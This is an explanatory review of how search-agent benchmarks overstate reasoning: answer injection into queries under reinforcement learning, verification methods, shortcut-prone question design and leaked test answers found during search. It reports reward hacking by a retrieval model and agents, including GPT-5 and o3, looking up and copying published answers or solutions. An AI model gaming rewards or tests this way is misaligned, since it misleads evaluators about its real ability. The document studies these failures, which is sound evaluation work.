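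Guessing an answer before searching probably helps more on TriviaQA than on SQuAD. One TriviaQA question asks who founded the off-Broadway theater where the musical *Hair* opened. A model that guesses Joseph Papp from memory can put his name in the query without first identifying the theater. Annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, so the questions already share distinctive words with the passage that answers them. A guess therefore adds little to a search for a question such as "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?"

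### Adaptive and inflated at once

Jiang describes the pattern as an adaptive strategy that injects more knowledge where it helps and less where it doesn't. When describing the cleaning test, the developers also warn that injection may be "artificially inflating retrieval performance". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can learn to do what earns rewards even if those rewards don't track what people want from retrieval.

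Suppose the model's first query for the footbridge question uses only words from the question, and the Rennick biography ranks 30th. No higher-ranked passage mentions Kelso, so the query scores 2 points. The second query adds "Kelso", and the top result is a passage about the town's rugby club. This query scores 5 points because the passage contains the right string, although it has nothing to do with Rennick. Over thousands of trials, the model will learn to put answers in its queries whenever it knows them. It has adapted well to the reward, but the score overstates how much evidence it finds.

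In Natural Questions, the accepted answer to "who is currently the longest serving supreme court justice" is Anthony Kennedy. Kennedy retired in July 2018, and DeepRetrieval searches a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. A query containing "Anthony Kennedy" could therefore earn the full reward by retrieving a passage about his retirement, even though that passage would show the answer is wrong.

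It is less clear whether the model learned when to inject answers into its queries. The cleaning test counts only correct answers, so it misses queries with wrong guesses. A model that guessed equally often on every dataset would still show the highest injection rate on the one where it knew the most answers. The developers report high injection rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SQuAD, where DeepRetrieval's was low, which is some evidence against this explanation, but those models also know far more than a 3-billion-parameter model does. Counting wrong guesses too, before and after training, would show whether training changed how often the model guesses on each dataset or only how often its guesses are correct.

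Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, found that reinforcement learning teaches a language model to fit its queries to the retriever it uses. A model that can learn this can probably also learn that guessing helps on trivia questions, so guessing first may be a learned strategy.

Injection does not explain all of DeepRetrieval's gains. Its largest improvements came in medical literature searches, where the goal is to find every relevant paper and there is no short answer to name. On PubMed it found 65.07% of the relevant publications, compared with 24.68% for the best earlier system, and on a register of clinical trials it found 63.18%, compared with 32.11%. The model may have remembered some useful drug names or study titles, but it could not have made these gains by putting a single remembered answer in the query.

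### Checking on purpose

DeepRetrieval's reward does not check whether the retrieved passage supports the answer. A defence of guess-and-check search needs a system that does, such as FineVerify. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that verifying a specific candidate is much easier than producing the answer from scratch.

The system first splits a question into smaller ones that each test a single requirement. For a BrowseComp-style question about an unnamed school, one might ask whether the school held a three-day event in a given year, and another whether it held a graduation ceremony in the next. An agent then searches and proposes a candidate. The same language model, acting as a verifier, looks for evidence on each requirement and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. The candidate's score is the share of requirements marked as supported:

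*s* = (number supported) / *m*

where *m* is the number of requirements. A school that held the event but has no record of the ceremony scores 0.5. The system stops as soon as a candidate scores 1. If none does, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four search benchmarks with two models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared it with a single attempt and with other ways of choosing among four attempts. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer, and best-of-N picks the one with the highest confidence reported by the model. In solution aggregation, the model is given all the candidates and produces a final answer. The table gives accuracy for GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus and the average over all questions for both models.

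| Method | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, average | Gemini 3 Flash, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 49.5% | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Majority voting | 49.5% | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Best-of-N | 59.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Solution aggregation | 59.5% | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 60.5% | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's average by 8.2 points over a single attempt, but most of that gain came from making four attempts and having a sensible way to choose among them. Its advantage over solution aggregation was 1.1 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.1 for Gemini, though it cost less to run. The advantage grew with more attempts. With 12, GPT-5-mini reached 67.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, above the larger GPT-5 in the same setup, and with 16 it reached 70.0%. Majority voting hardly improved, because on hard questions the right answer may appear only once among many plausible wrong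 ones.

On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify picked a right answer 99.2% of the time when at least one of the four candidates was right. Its overall accuracy was 60.5%, so GPT-5-mini had proposed the right answer for only about 61% of the questions. Nearly all of the errors came from questions where none of the candidates was right, which fits the claim that these questions are easy to check. A model that has memorized more, and so proposes better candidates, could therefore score higher without checking any better.

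However, FineVerify's candidate answers came from full searches, so the results support checking an answer before giving it. They don't show whether an agent should guess from memory before it reads anything.

Careful checking can show that the answer key is wrong. Zhao and colleagues used the verifier's records to audit their 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions and identified 10 with errors. In some, the official answer did not meet one of the question's requirements, so an agent that simply recalled it would have scored a point for a wrong answer. In others, more than one answer met all the requirements.

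### When a check cannot fail

A check is useful only if a wrong guess would probably fail it. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right, *r* the chance that the search seems to support a right guess, and *w* the chance that it seems to support a wrong one. The chance that a confirmed guess is right is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If 20% of guesses are right and the check confirms 90% of those, the reliability of a confirmed guess depends on how often the check also seems to support wrong guesses. With a strict check that does so for 2% of wrong guesses, a confirmed guess is right about 92% of the time. With a lax check that does so for 30%, it is right about 43% of the time.

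A query that names an answer tends to raise *w*. A search for "Margaret Rennick born Melrose" favors pages that mention Melrose, and a careless reader may take one of them as confirmation. "Margaret Rennick birthplace" is a fairer test, because a page that lists Kelso as her birthplace has as good a chance of appearing as one that lists Melrose. An agent can therefore start with a guess and still leave it out of the query that tests it. The argument for guessing first justifies forming a hypothesis, but it gives less support to putting the hypothesized answer in the query.

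In FineVerify, Zhao and colleagues tested a more lenient check by counting a requirement as supported when there was no evidence either way. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% it achieved with one unchecked attempt. This is probably because any candidate with no evidence against it now got a perfect score, which ended the search. Giving half credit for missing evidence did not reduce accuracy, which was 61.0%. Gemini's accuracy fell less under the lenient rule, from 66.5% to 64.5%, and stayed above its single-attempt score of 60.5%.

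Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. Search agents could have a similar weakness, but the evidence is indirect. Pagadala and colleagues gave their agents a wrong answer as a starting hint, and retrieving more of the right documents barely improved accuracy. The agents may have stuck to the hint, or they may just have been poor at using documents. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, which fits the second explanation. A better test would give the same agent the same documents with a right hint, a wrong hint and no hint, and count how often it changed its answer.

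The argument from usefulness also applies only to answers that are both correct and supported, and the usual accuracy score doesn't measure support. The argument is strongest for users whose questions resemble the benchmark's. A good memory for trivia and film history is little help in searching a company's internal files, which were not in any model's training data. A score that depends on remembered answers, even carefully checked ones, is therefore a poor guide to choosing an agent for that work.

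## The view that badly built questions invite the shortcut

The arguments so far have been about what the model does with the questions, but other researchers blame the questions themselves. They argue that an agent can skip part of a search because the question's writer left a shortcut in the wording, such as a name the agent was supposed to find or a clue that fits only one answer. If they are right, better questions would remove much of the problem without any change to the models.

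### Questions whose writers knew the answer

This complaint predates search agents. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) examined what the question writers for five datasets knew when they wrote. The questions in Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec came from people using search engines, who presumably wanted answers they did not have. TriviaQA's writers already knew the answer, and SQuAD's writers were also looking at the paragraph that contained it.

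People who write questions already knowing the answer tend to leave hints. One SQuAD question asks which AAA auto club, other than the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". The answer is the California State Automobile Association, and the question already contains the words "California" and "Automobile".

If such hints matter, simple word matching should do well on TriviaQA and SQuAD. Lee and colleagues compared the keyword formula BM25 with a retriever they had trained to match questions and passages by meaning. The table shows the share of test questions each system answered exactly right.

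| Dataset | Writers knew the answer | Keyword search | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7% | 36.4% |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2% | 20.2% |

The trained retriever won by 7 to 19 points on the questions from search engines and lost on the other two sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The SQuAD result probably exaggerates the effect. Its roughly 100,000 questions come from only 536 documents, so Lee and colleagues advise against training a retriever on it. On TriviaQA the trained retriever lost by only 2 points, but it had none of the large advantage it showed on the search-engine questions.

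### Steps that a reader can skip

HotpotQA's questions are supposed to need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, a system receives those two paragraphs along with eight distractors, paragraphs that resemble the question but do not help answer it. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. It scored 67.1 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. The best system they compared it with scored 69.8.

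One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The solver is meant to find that the reserve protects bonobos and then that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the solver can go straight to it and ignore the reserve.

People can take the shortcut too. When Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing, the students scored 82.1, compared with 87.4 for students who had all ten paragraphs. The researchers then checked 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 needed more than one step. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo question. In 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures.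 The company had one founder, so the shipbuilding clue is unnecessary. Eight were single-step questions to begin with, and four had faulty answers.

Weak distractors should matter less to an agent that searches the whole web, where many paragraphs describe animals. When Min and colleagues made their model search all of Wikipedia, its score fell to 38.4, but much of that drop came from poor retrieval. Adding the two necessary paragraphs to 500 retrieved ones raised the score from 39.1 to 53.1, so even 500 distractors did not force the model to combine paragraphs. Redundant clues are a problem however many documents there are, because an agent that looks up the founder of Kaiser Ventures still needs only one search.

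Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to build a dataset in which every step was necessary. They explain this aim with a calculation. Suppose a model gets any single step right with probability *p*, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ at most, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability *r*, however many steps there are. A good dataset therefore keeps *r* well below *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.8 and there are four steps, *p*ᵏ is about 0.41, and a model does better by skipping whenever *r* is higher than that.

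MuSiQue joins single-step questions into chains of two to four steps and tests each link. In the footbridge example, the second step is "Where was Margaret Rennick born?" The test would blank out her name, give trained models "Where was ___ born?" with ten paragraphs, and reject the link if the models could still find Kelso. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed. A model that could read only one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA, 59.2 on MuSiQue without the filter, and 32.0 on the finished dataset. The filter therefore made a large difference, although the final score means that some shortcuts remained.

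The filter was designed for systems that read supplied paragraphs, and it does little to stop models from answering from memory. Trivedi and colleagues also wanted each step to be unanswerable without its paragraph, but they enforced this directly only on the questions that start a link, using models from around 2020. One of their examples asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia, which a current model can probably answer without reading anything.

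The filter also doesn't stop an agent from naming a suspected answer in a query. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that splits MuSiQue questions into steps and searches for each one. After six failed queries on a step, it prompts a language model to guess the answer and searches for the guess. The agent later checks its final answer against the chain of facts it has established, so it is deliberately using guess-and-check search, even though MuSiQue was designed to require every step.

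### Questions that describe the path or the answer

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the complaint to newer benchmarks. It distinguishes two kinds of hint and illustrates them with questions about an Australian family. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" contains a path hint because the wording shows which relatives to look up and in what order. The footbridge question also contains one, since it lays out the steps of finding the designer and then the birthplace.

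A specification hint lists attributes that together fit only one answer. One question, for example, asks for a radio presenter who used to play football and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. Song and colleagues classify BrowseComp as a benchmark that uses such hints. They argue that these questions test whether an agent can filter possible answers against a list of attributes, and that real users rarely supply so much guidance.

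The researchers' own benchmark, WebDetective, includes the simple question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" Ordinary Wikipedia would answer this in one step, so they removed the direct connection between Kane and his father. The agent has to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then her husband Graham. The researchers also masked names throughout their copy of Wikipedia, so that an agent can discover each person only by visiting the previous person's page. Searching for "Graham Cornes" at the start should therefore turn up nothing useful.

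*Demystifying Deep Search* builds its questions by taking simple question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, removing the direct link and having a program find the shortest remaining path. A question passed only if Qwen3-235B, a large language model, could not answer it from memory, could answer it when given one sentence of evidence from each page on the path, and could not when any one of those sentences was missing. About 450 questions passed. Two researchers read them all and kept 200, with an average of 2.85 steps.

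The researchers tested 25 models, each with up to 40 tool calls per question. They counted a model as having all the evidence if it had visited the necessary pages, could supply any missing facts when asked for them directly, or had found another route that supported the answer.

| Model | Had all the evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% |
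| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% |

The highest score was o3-Pro's 56.0%. All the models are from 2025, and current ones may do much better. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the order of the top three could be chance, but the gap between the columns is too large for that. Most models had the facts they needed far more often than they gave the right answer, which fits the results of Selvam and Ghosh.

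The effect of the missing hints is harder to judge because Song and colleagues did not ask about the same family, with the same masked pages, in all three wordings. The low scores could come from the masking, the limit on how much text a model could hold at once, or the chains themselves. For example, to identify Kane's father through his brother's stepmother, an agent must assume that the brothers have the same father and that the stepmother has not remarried, so it could find Graham Cornes and still reasonably hesitate to name him.

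Removing hints also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, and may make it easier. A model that has read about Australian football can answer "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" but might not recognize the same man from a list of vague attributes. The memory check removed only the questions Qwen3-235B could answer from memory. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24.0% of the questions correctly but had all the evidence for only 16.0%, so it answered at least 8% of the questions correctly without all the evidence, presumably by guessing or remembering.

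Song and colleagues do not regard answering partly from memory as cheating. One of their scores gives extra credit to an agent that searches, fills the remaining gap from memory and reaches the right answer in no more steps than the reference path. The same behavior would be a shortcut under the rule Deng and colleagues set for their reference solver.

### The cheapest route to an answer

Deng and colleagues' questions describe an unnamed answer through several clues, so Song and colleagues would say that the questions contain specification hints. Deng and colleagues accept the use of clues but are concerned about whether a few of them are enough to find the answer.

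For a set of clues *P*, let Ans(*P*) be all the candidates that fit every clue in it. *P* is an identifying subset if only the correct answer *y* is left:

Ans(*P*) = {*y*}

The full list of clues must identify a single answer, or the question would have more than one. Smaller sets of those clues may also identify it, and an agent needs only one such set.

Suppose someone tries to make the footbridge question harder by asking "Which Scottish town has a ruined abbey and a rugby club, and was the birthplace of the designer of the Aldbury footbridge?" The abbey and rugby club clues fit several towns, including Kelso, Melrose and Jedburgh. The birthplace clue fits only Kelso, so it is an identifying subset by itself, and an agent can ignore the rest of the question.

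Let *Q*(*P*) be the smallest number of searches that can establish the clues in *P* for the correct answer, when each query may use only names and numbers from the question or from earlier results. The cost of the cheapest route is then

*L* = the minimum of *Q*(*P*) over all identifying subsets *P*

If *D* is the average number of searches that the best possible reference solver needs when it succeeds, then *D* ≥ *L*. The solver may answer only after it has verified an identifying subset. Its queries form a permitted route to that subset, and no permitted route to any identifying subset is shorter than *L*.

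For the longer footbridge question, *L* is 2, the same as for the original. Adding a clue to a question that already has a single answer can never raise *L*, because every subset of clues that identified the answer before still does. A new clue can lower *L* if it creates a shorter route to the answer. So a long, complicated question may take no more searching than a short one.

Deng and colleagues break the cost down further. *M*(*P*) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the agent could run them in any order. The dependency depth, dep(*P*), is the length of the longest chain in which each search needs something that the one before it turned up. A route has to be at least as long as either of these, so

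*Q*(*P*) ≥ max(*M*(*P*), dep(*P*))

The footbridge question has an *M* of 2 and a depth of 2. A question with three unrelated clues on three separate pages has an *M* of 3 but a depth of 1, because the agent could run all three searches at the start.

*L* is a minimum, and real searches usually take longer. If the clues fit thousands of people, the solver has to find and rule out many of them, even when a short route exists for someone who knows where to look. A model that already remembers some of the relevant facts can also go below *L*.

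Nobody can calculate these quantities for the open web, so Deng and colleagues measured what agents did. They ran a large Qwen model on 200 questions from each of several collections of training questions. On OpenSeeker, successful runs took 84.7 searches on average, but the answer first appeared, in a result or in the model's own text, after 9.3, so most of the searching came afterwards. On FORT, the researchers' own collection, successful runs took 141.0 searches and the answer first appeared after 46.9.

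### Four ways to make the footbridge question too easy

The framework leads to four risks. In the table, *L* starts at 2.

| Risk | In the footbridge example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One document covers several clues | A leaflet mentions "Kelso-born Margaret Rennick" and her footbridge | *L* falls to 1 |
| One clue is too specific | The question adds that the town lies where the Teviot meets the Tweed | *L* falls to 1 |
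| The question exposes a name or number | The question says that Margaret Rennick designed the bridge | *L* falls to 1 |
| The model has prior knowledge | The model remembers that Rennick designed the bridge | *L* stays at 2, but this model needs one search |

A question most clearly produces a near-neighbour query when it exposes a name. If the question names Rennick, an agent that has never heard of her will start by searching for "Margaret Rennick birthplace". An agent that remembered her and skipped a step would send the same query. Anyone who counted such queries without looking at the question would blame the model for a mistake the question's writer made.

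A number can also create a shortcut. If the question gave the exact date the designer died, an agent could search for engineers who died that day and find Rennick without looking for the bridge.

Deng and colleagues give a real case of each risk. In one, the question gave clues about a Pacific holding company's formation, its origins in Apia and its founder's hotel career. The agent's first query returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and described it well enough to make it the obvious candidate. In another, four separate clues pointed to a year. The agent searched for only one of them, an American television network's first regular color programs, and had 1951 as its main candidate after that one search.

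The exposed-phrase case involves a Canadian union leader who had said that people in his province wanted to work, not protest. The agent copied the phrase into its second query, and Jack Munro's name appeared in the results. The same query also contained the union's initials and the name of a city, neither of which is in the question. The agent had either worked these out or remembered them, so the exposed phrase may not be the only reason the search found him.

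In the example of prior knowledge, the question also contributed to the shortcut. It describes a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, a naval battle and the death of a legendary queen. The model proposed Cleopatra from memory before it searched for anything, as most people would. But the writer had picked one of the most famous women in history and described her by the best-known events of her time. This is the strongest point in favor of blaming the questions, because a model's knowledge can only help if the question asks about something the model knows and describes it recognizably.

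### Removing the controls

FORT's question-writing system has controls aimed at each risk:

- It starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones with no English Wikipedia page, so that models are less likely to know them.
- It begins with a closed loop of related facts where it can, which makes it easier to refer to people and places without naming them.
- It takes facts from different kinds of sources, so that one page is less likely to cover several clues.
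- It derives new facts that no page is likely to state, for example that two performers gave concerts at the same venue.
- It prefers generic facts. "Worked at a university in France" is a better clue to Marie Curie than her two Nobel Prizes.
- It blurs exact values, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century".

A strong search agent then attempts each draft. If the agent finds the answer in too few searches or can't find it at all, the system revises the question once.

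Deng and colleagues tested the six controls by removing them one after another and measuring how a search agent did on 3,000 questions. With all six in place, the agent answered 64.2% correctly, and in 12.7% of its successful runs it named the answer before it appeared in any search result. With all six removed, the figures rose to 92.0% and 26.1%.

Those percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as counts per 100 questions. Without the controls, the number of questions the agent answered correctly by naming the answer before finding evidence for it rose from about 8 to 24, and other correct answers rose from about 56 to 68. More than half of the increase in accuracy therefore came from runs in which the agent named the answer first. This is good evidence that the choice and wording of questions affect how often models rely on something other than search results.

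The experiment shows the joint effect of the six controls. Because each removal came on top of earlier ones, its apparent effect depends on the order. The researchers also removed three controls individually, with these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches before the answer appeared | Answer before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without obscure subjects | 72.0% | 13.0 | 15.3% |
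| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without blurred values | 78.8% | 9.3 | 14.8% |

Blurring had the largest effect on accuracy, which suggests that exact names and numbers are the easiest shortcut for an agent to use. Its effect on answer-before-evidence was small. Each version had roughly 2,000 successful runs, so a difference of 1 point could easily be chance, and 2 points is barely more than chance would explain. The three separate increases add up to 5.7 points, while all six controls together account for 13.4. The remaining 7.7 points must come from the other three controls or from the way the controls combine, and the published results do not separate these.

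Some of the change may have nothing to do with shortcuts. The questions in a version without obscure subjects are about different, better-known things, which have more pages written about them, so honest searching would also be easier. A cleaner test would keep the same answers and underlying facts and change only the wording.

The memory view also remains plausible under the full set of controls. Even when questions covered obscure subjects, used blurred clues and went through a round of revision, the agent named the answer first in about one in eight successful runs. Some of these cases may be deductions from partial evidence, but better wording did not eliminate them.

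### Hard questions and broken ones

One objection is that a question can become hard by becoming vague. If "1863" turns into "the second half of the nineteenth century" and a named city into "a European capital", several answers may fit. The scorer then marks an agent wrong for giving a correct answer other than the expected one, and low accuracy would be a sign of bad questions.

Deng and colleagues tested for this by auditing 150 questions: 50 that had needed no revision, 50 that the system had revised because they were too easy, and 50 that it had revised because the agent could not solve them. They also included the original drafts of the revised questions, for 250 versions in all. Three annotators with research training judged each version without knowing which group it came from.

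| Group | Version | Answer correct | Evidence supports it | Only one answer | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision needed | Final | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Too easy | Before | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Too easy | After | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Not solved | Before | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Not solved | After | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

The objection is partly right. Making the easy questions harder did make them less clear, but the drop from 98% to 92% is only three questions in a sample of 50. The unsolved drafts provide stronger evidence. More than a quarter of them had a second valid answer, so some of the agent's failures came from flawed questions. Revision fixed most of these. In one draft, clues such as "a certain European capital" and "a region" also fitted an unrelated person, so the system narrowed them to the capital of a Central European federal republic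 and "a federated state".

Between 6% and 10% of the final questions in each group still had more than one answer. The researchers sampled groups of equal size, so the table does not give an error rate for the whole collection, and it covers only successful revisions. Zhao and colleagues' audit of BrowseComp-Plus found errors in 5% of questions, so FORT does not look unusually bad. But an error rate of this size makes small differences between agents less conclusive, especially as scores approach 90%.

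The annotators did not judge whether the questions were natural, and many are not. One revised question asks about a film whose running time in minutes has three digits that "sum to a multiple of 5", released in the year of an aviation incident during the Cold War. The draft was also unnatural, but it said that the Soviet Union shot the target down and that the digits summed to 10, which made the film too easy to identify.

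Lee and colleagues' findings suggest a different remedy: collecting questions from people who do not know the answer. Such questions contain no deliberate clues and resemble what users ask, but they tend to be about well-known things, which models are likely to remember. At least a fifth of the queries DeepRetrieval wrote for Natural Questions contained an answer that the model had supplied itself. FORT's questions reduce the use of memory, but they look like puzzles.

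The puzzles seem to be useful for training. Deng and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on search records from different versions of FORT. It scored 61.9% on BrowseComp after training on the full version and 54.9% after training on the version without the six controls. But BrowseComp's questions are much like FORT's, so this does not show that the model became better at the searches people ordinarily need. Similarly, a high score on a benchmark of such puzzles is better evidence of searching than a high score on HotpotQA, but few users will ever request that kind of search.

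## The view that published test answers on the open web are the main threat

Once somebody posts a question online with its answer, an agent searching the live web can find both, so even an obscure and deliberately vague question becomes easy. The agent does not need to have memorized the answer, and the question can be well worded. Researchers who study this search-time contamination argue that it threatens any public benchmark, and that search agents' scores therefore overstate how well the agents reason.

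### How a query finds the test itself

Suppose a dataset page lists the question "In which town was the designer of the Aldbury footbridge born?" with "Kelso" in the next column. If an agent searches for the whole question, that page will probably rank first, because no other page shares as many words with the query.

Every word of this query comes from the question, so Deng and colleagues' rule would allow it. A check for names that the agent added to its queries can't detect this shortcut, so an auditor has to look at what the search returned.

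If a question reads like an exam item, an agent may also search for the test more directly by adding a benchmark's name or a word such as "quiz" to its query. Such queries favor dataset pages and exam-preparation sites. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar behavior in tests based on old hacking competitions, where OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looked online for published solutions and in four cases passed a task that way.

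Some benchmark makers require people to request access before downloading the questions. Many also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI developers find the questions and remove them from training data. Neither precaution stops someone who has the questions from posting another copy, and some of the copies found on Hugging Face had no canary string.

### Blocking one website

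In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents found online copies of test answers. They tested three agents from Perplexity, whose service lets testers block websites and set date limits. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved any page whose web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

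On Humanity's Last Exam, this happened for about 3.4% of questions with each agent. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. Han and colleagues summarize the results as roughly 3%, although pooling the three benchmarks gives about 2%.

The address check is crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it missed every copy on other websites. It also didn't confirm that the page showed the answer. But the agents' records include some clear cases. In one, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and submitted that one instead.

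On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and another scored 20 points higher. On GPQA, agents did no better on contaminated questions. These comparisons could be misleading because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others. So Han and colleagues ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since the questions were the same both times, a difference in difficulty can't explain the fall. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for one agent, which the first comparison had not.

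The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If the 15% is in percentage points, an agent with 84 contaminated questions on Humanity's Last Exam loses about 13 correct answers out of 2,500 questions, or half a percentage point. That could change the ranking of agents with nearly equal scores, but it is less than o3's narrow lead of 2.2 points over o4-mini on this exam when Han and colleagues wrote.

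Answers also appear outside Hugging Face, so the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below their normal level but stayed well above the scores without search, so newer pages had evidently helped. Some of those pages may copy or discuss the test questions, but others contain new research that a searcher could legitimately use, so the fall does not measure leakage alone. The filter also relies on date information that some pages lack.

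Contamination depends on the search tool as well as the model. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that the companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Three levels of leakage

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the search for leaks to the rest of the web. They chose medical questions, which students and exam-preparation companies have copied widely. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open 30-billion-parameter agent whose full trajectories are available. They distinguished three levels of leakage.

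| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A web address that suggests test material | Match the address against a list of websites, benchmark names and keywords |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Find the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divide it by the question's length |
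| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its correct answer | Ask another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge the page |

For explicit answer leakage, the judge must find long verbatim passages from the question with the correct answer attached. A similar question about a patient of a different age does not count, and neither does a textbook page that helps the agent work out the answer.

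The judge is fairly reliable. People who checked the MedQA cases it flagged agreed with about 95% of them. On 160 questions from another benchmark, Medbullets, every case it flagged was real, and it found 83% of the cases that people found. The true number of leaked answers is therefore probably somewhat higher than reported.

The test for metadata leakage is much looser. Its keywords include "test", "quiz" and "question", so it could flag a page about blood tests or any address that contains the word "latest". It flagged about three-quarters of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams, but many of those searches may have found nothing improper.

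### What happens after an answer leaks

Wang and colleagues recorded the agent's current answer when a leak occurred and again one turn later. The table shows their results for explicit answer leakage on all six benchmarks. HLE-149 is a carefully checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One question can have several leaks.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Leaks | Correct at the leak | Correct one turn later | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
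|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 39 | 7.7% | 89.7% | 4.21 (2.89–6.13) |
| MMLU, medical | 42 of 544 | 56 | 17.9% | 82.1% | 2.21 (1.54–3.18) |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 769 | 19.3% | 79.5% | 2.27 (2.03–2.53) |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 25 | 8.0% | 48.0% | 2.49 (1.53–4.05) |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 | 5 | 20.0% | 100% | 8.92 (2.46–32.35) |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 10 | 0% | 80.0% | 2.20 (0.99–4.86) |

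The starting figures for these jumps are low partly because the researchers counted a turn as wrong whenever the agent had not yet stated an answer. An agent in the middle of a search often hasn't, even if it is about to get the question right. Tongyi answered 89.0% of all MedQA questions correctly with its search tool turned off, so it would probably have got most of the 34 leaked ones right anyway. The rise from 7.7% to 89.7% shows that the agent settles on an answer soon after it sees one, but not that the leak added 82 points of accuracy.

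The hazard ratio comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long it takes for something to happen to a patient. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. The hazard at turn *t* is the chance that an agent gives a correct answer at that turn if it has not given one before. The model is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard with no leakage, and each *x* changes from 0 to 1 once that level of leakage has occurred. The hazard ratio for a level is exp(β), the factor by which the hazard changes. Suppose that 5 in 100 unfinished runs would normally reach the right answer at a given turn. With MedQA's ratio of 4.21, about 21 in 100 would do so after seeing a leaked answer.

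On every benchmark, the agent reached correct answers at least twice as fast after an explicit leak, although the interval for Medbullets just includes 1, which would mean no effect. After metadata leakage, the agent tended to take longer, with a ratio below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. For question-context leakage, the ratio was reliably below 1 on MedQA and MedMCQA and too uncertain to interpret on the rest. However, finding the question without its answer made the agent more likely to find the answer later, with ratios between 2.50 and 6.74 on four benchmarks.

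A leaked answer does not always help immediately. Some websites list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, so an agent that copies the letter "B" may choose the wrong option. Tongyi sometimes took another turn or two to detect the mismatch.

HLE-149 has the highest hazard ratio, but the evidence for it is the weakest, with only five leaks on three questions and an interval from 2.46 to 32.35. The agent's perfect score after a leak is also based on only three questions.

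### How much leaks add to a score

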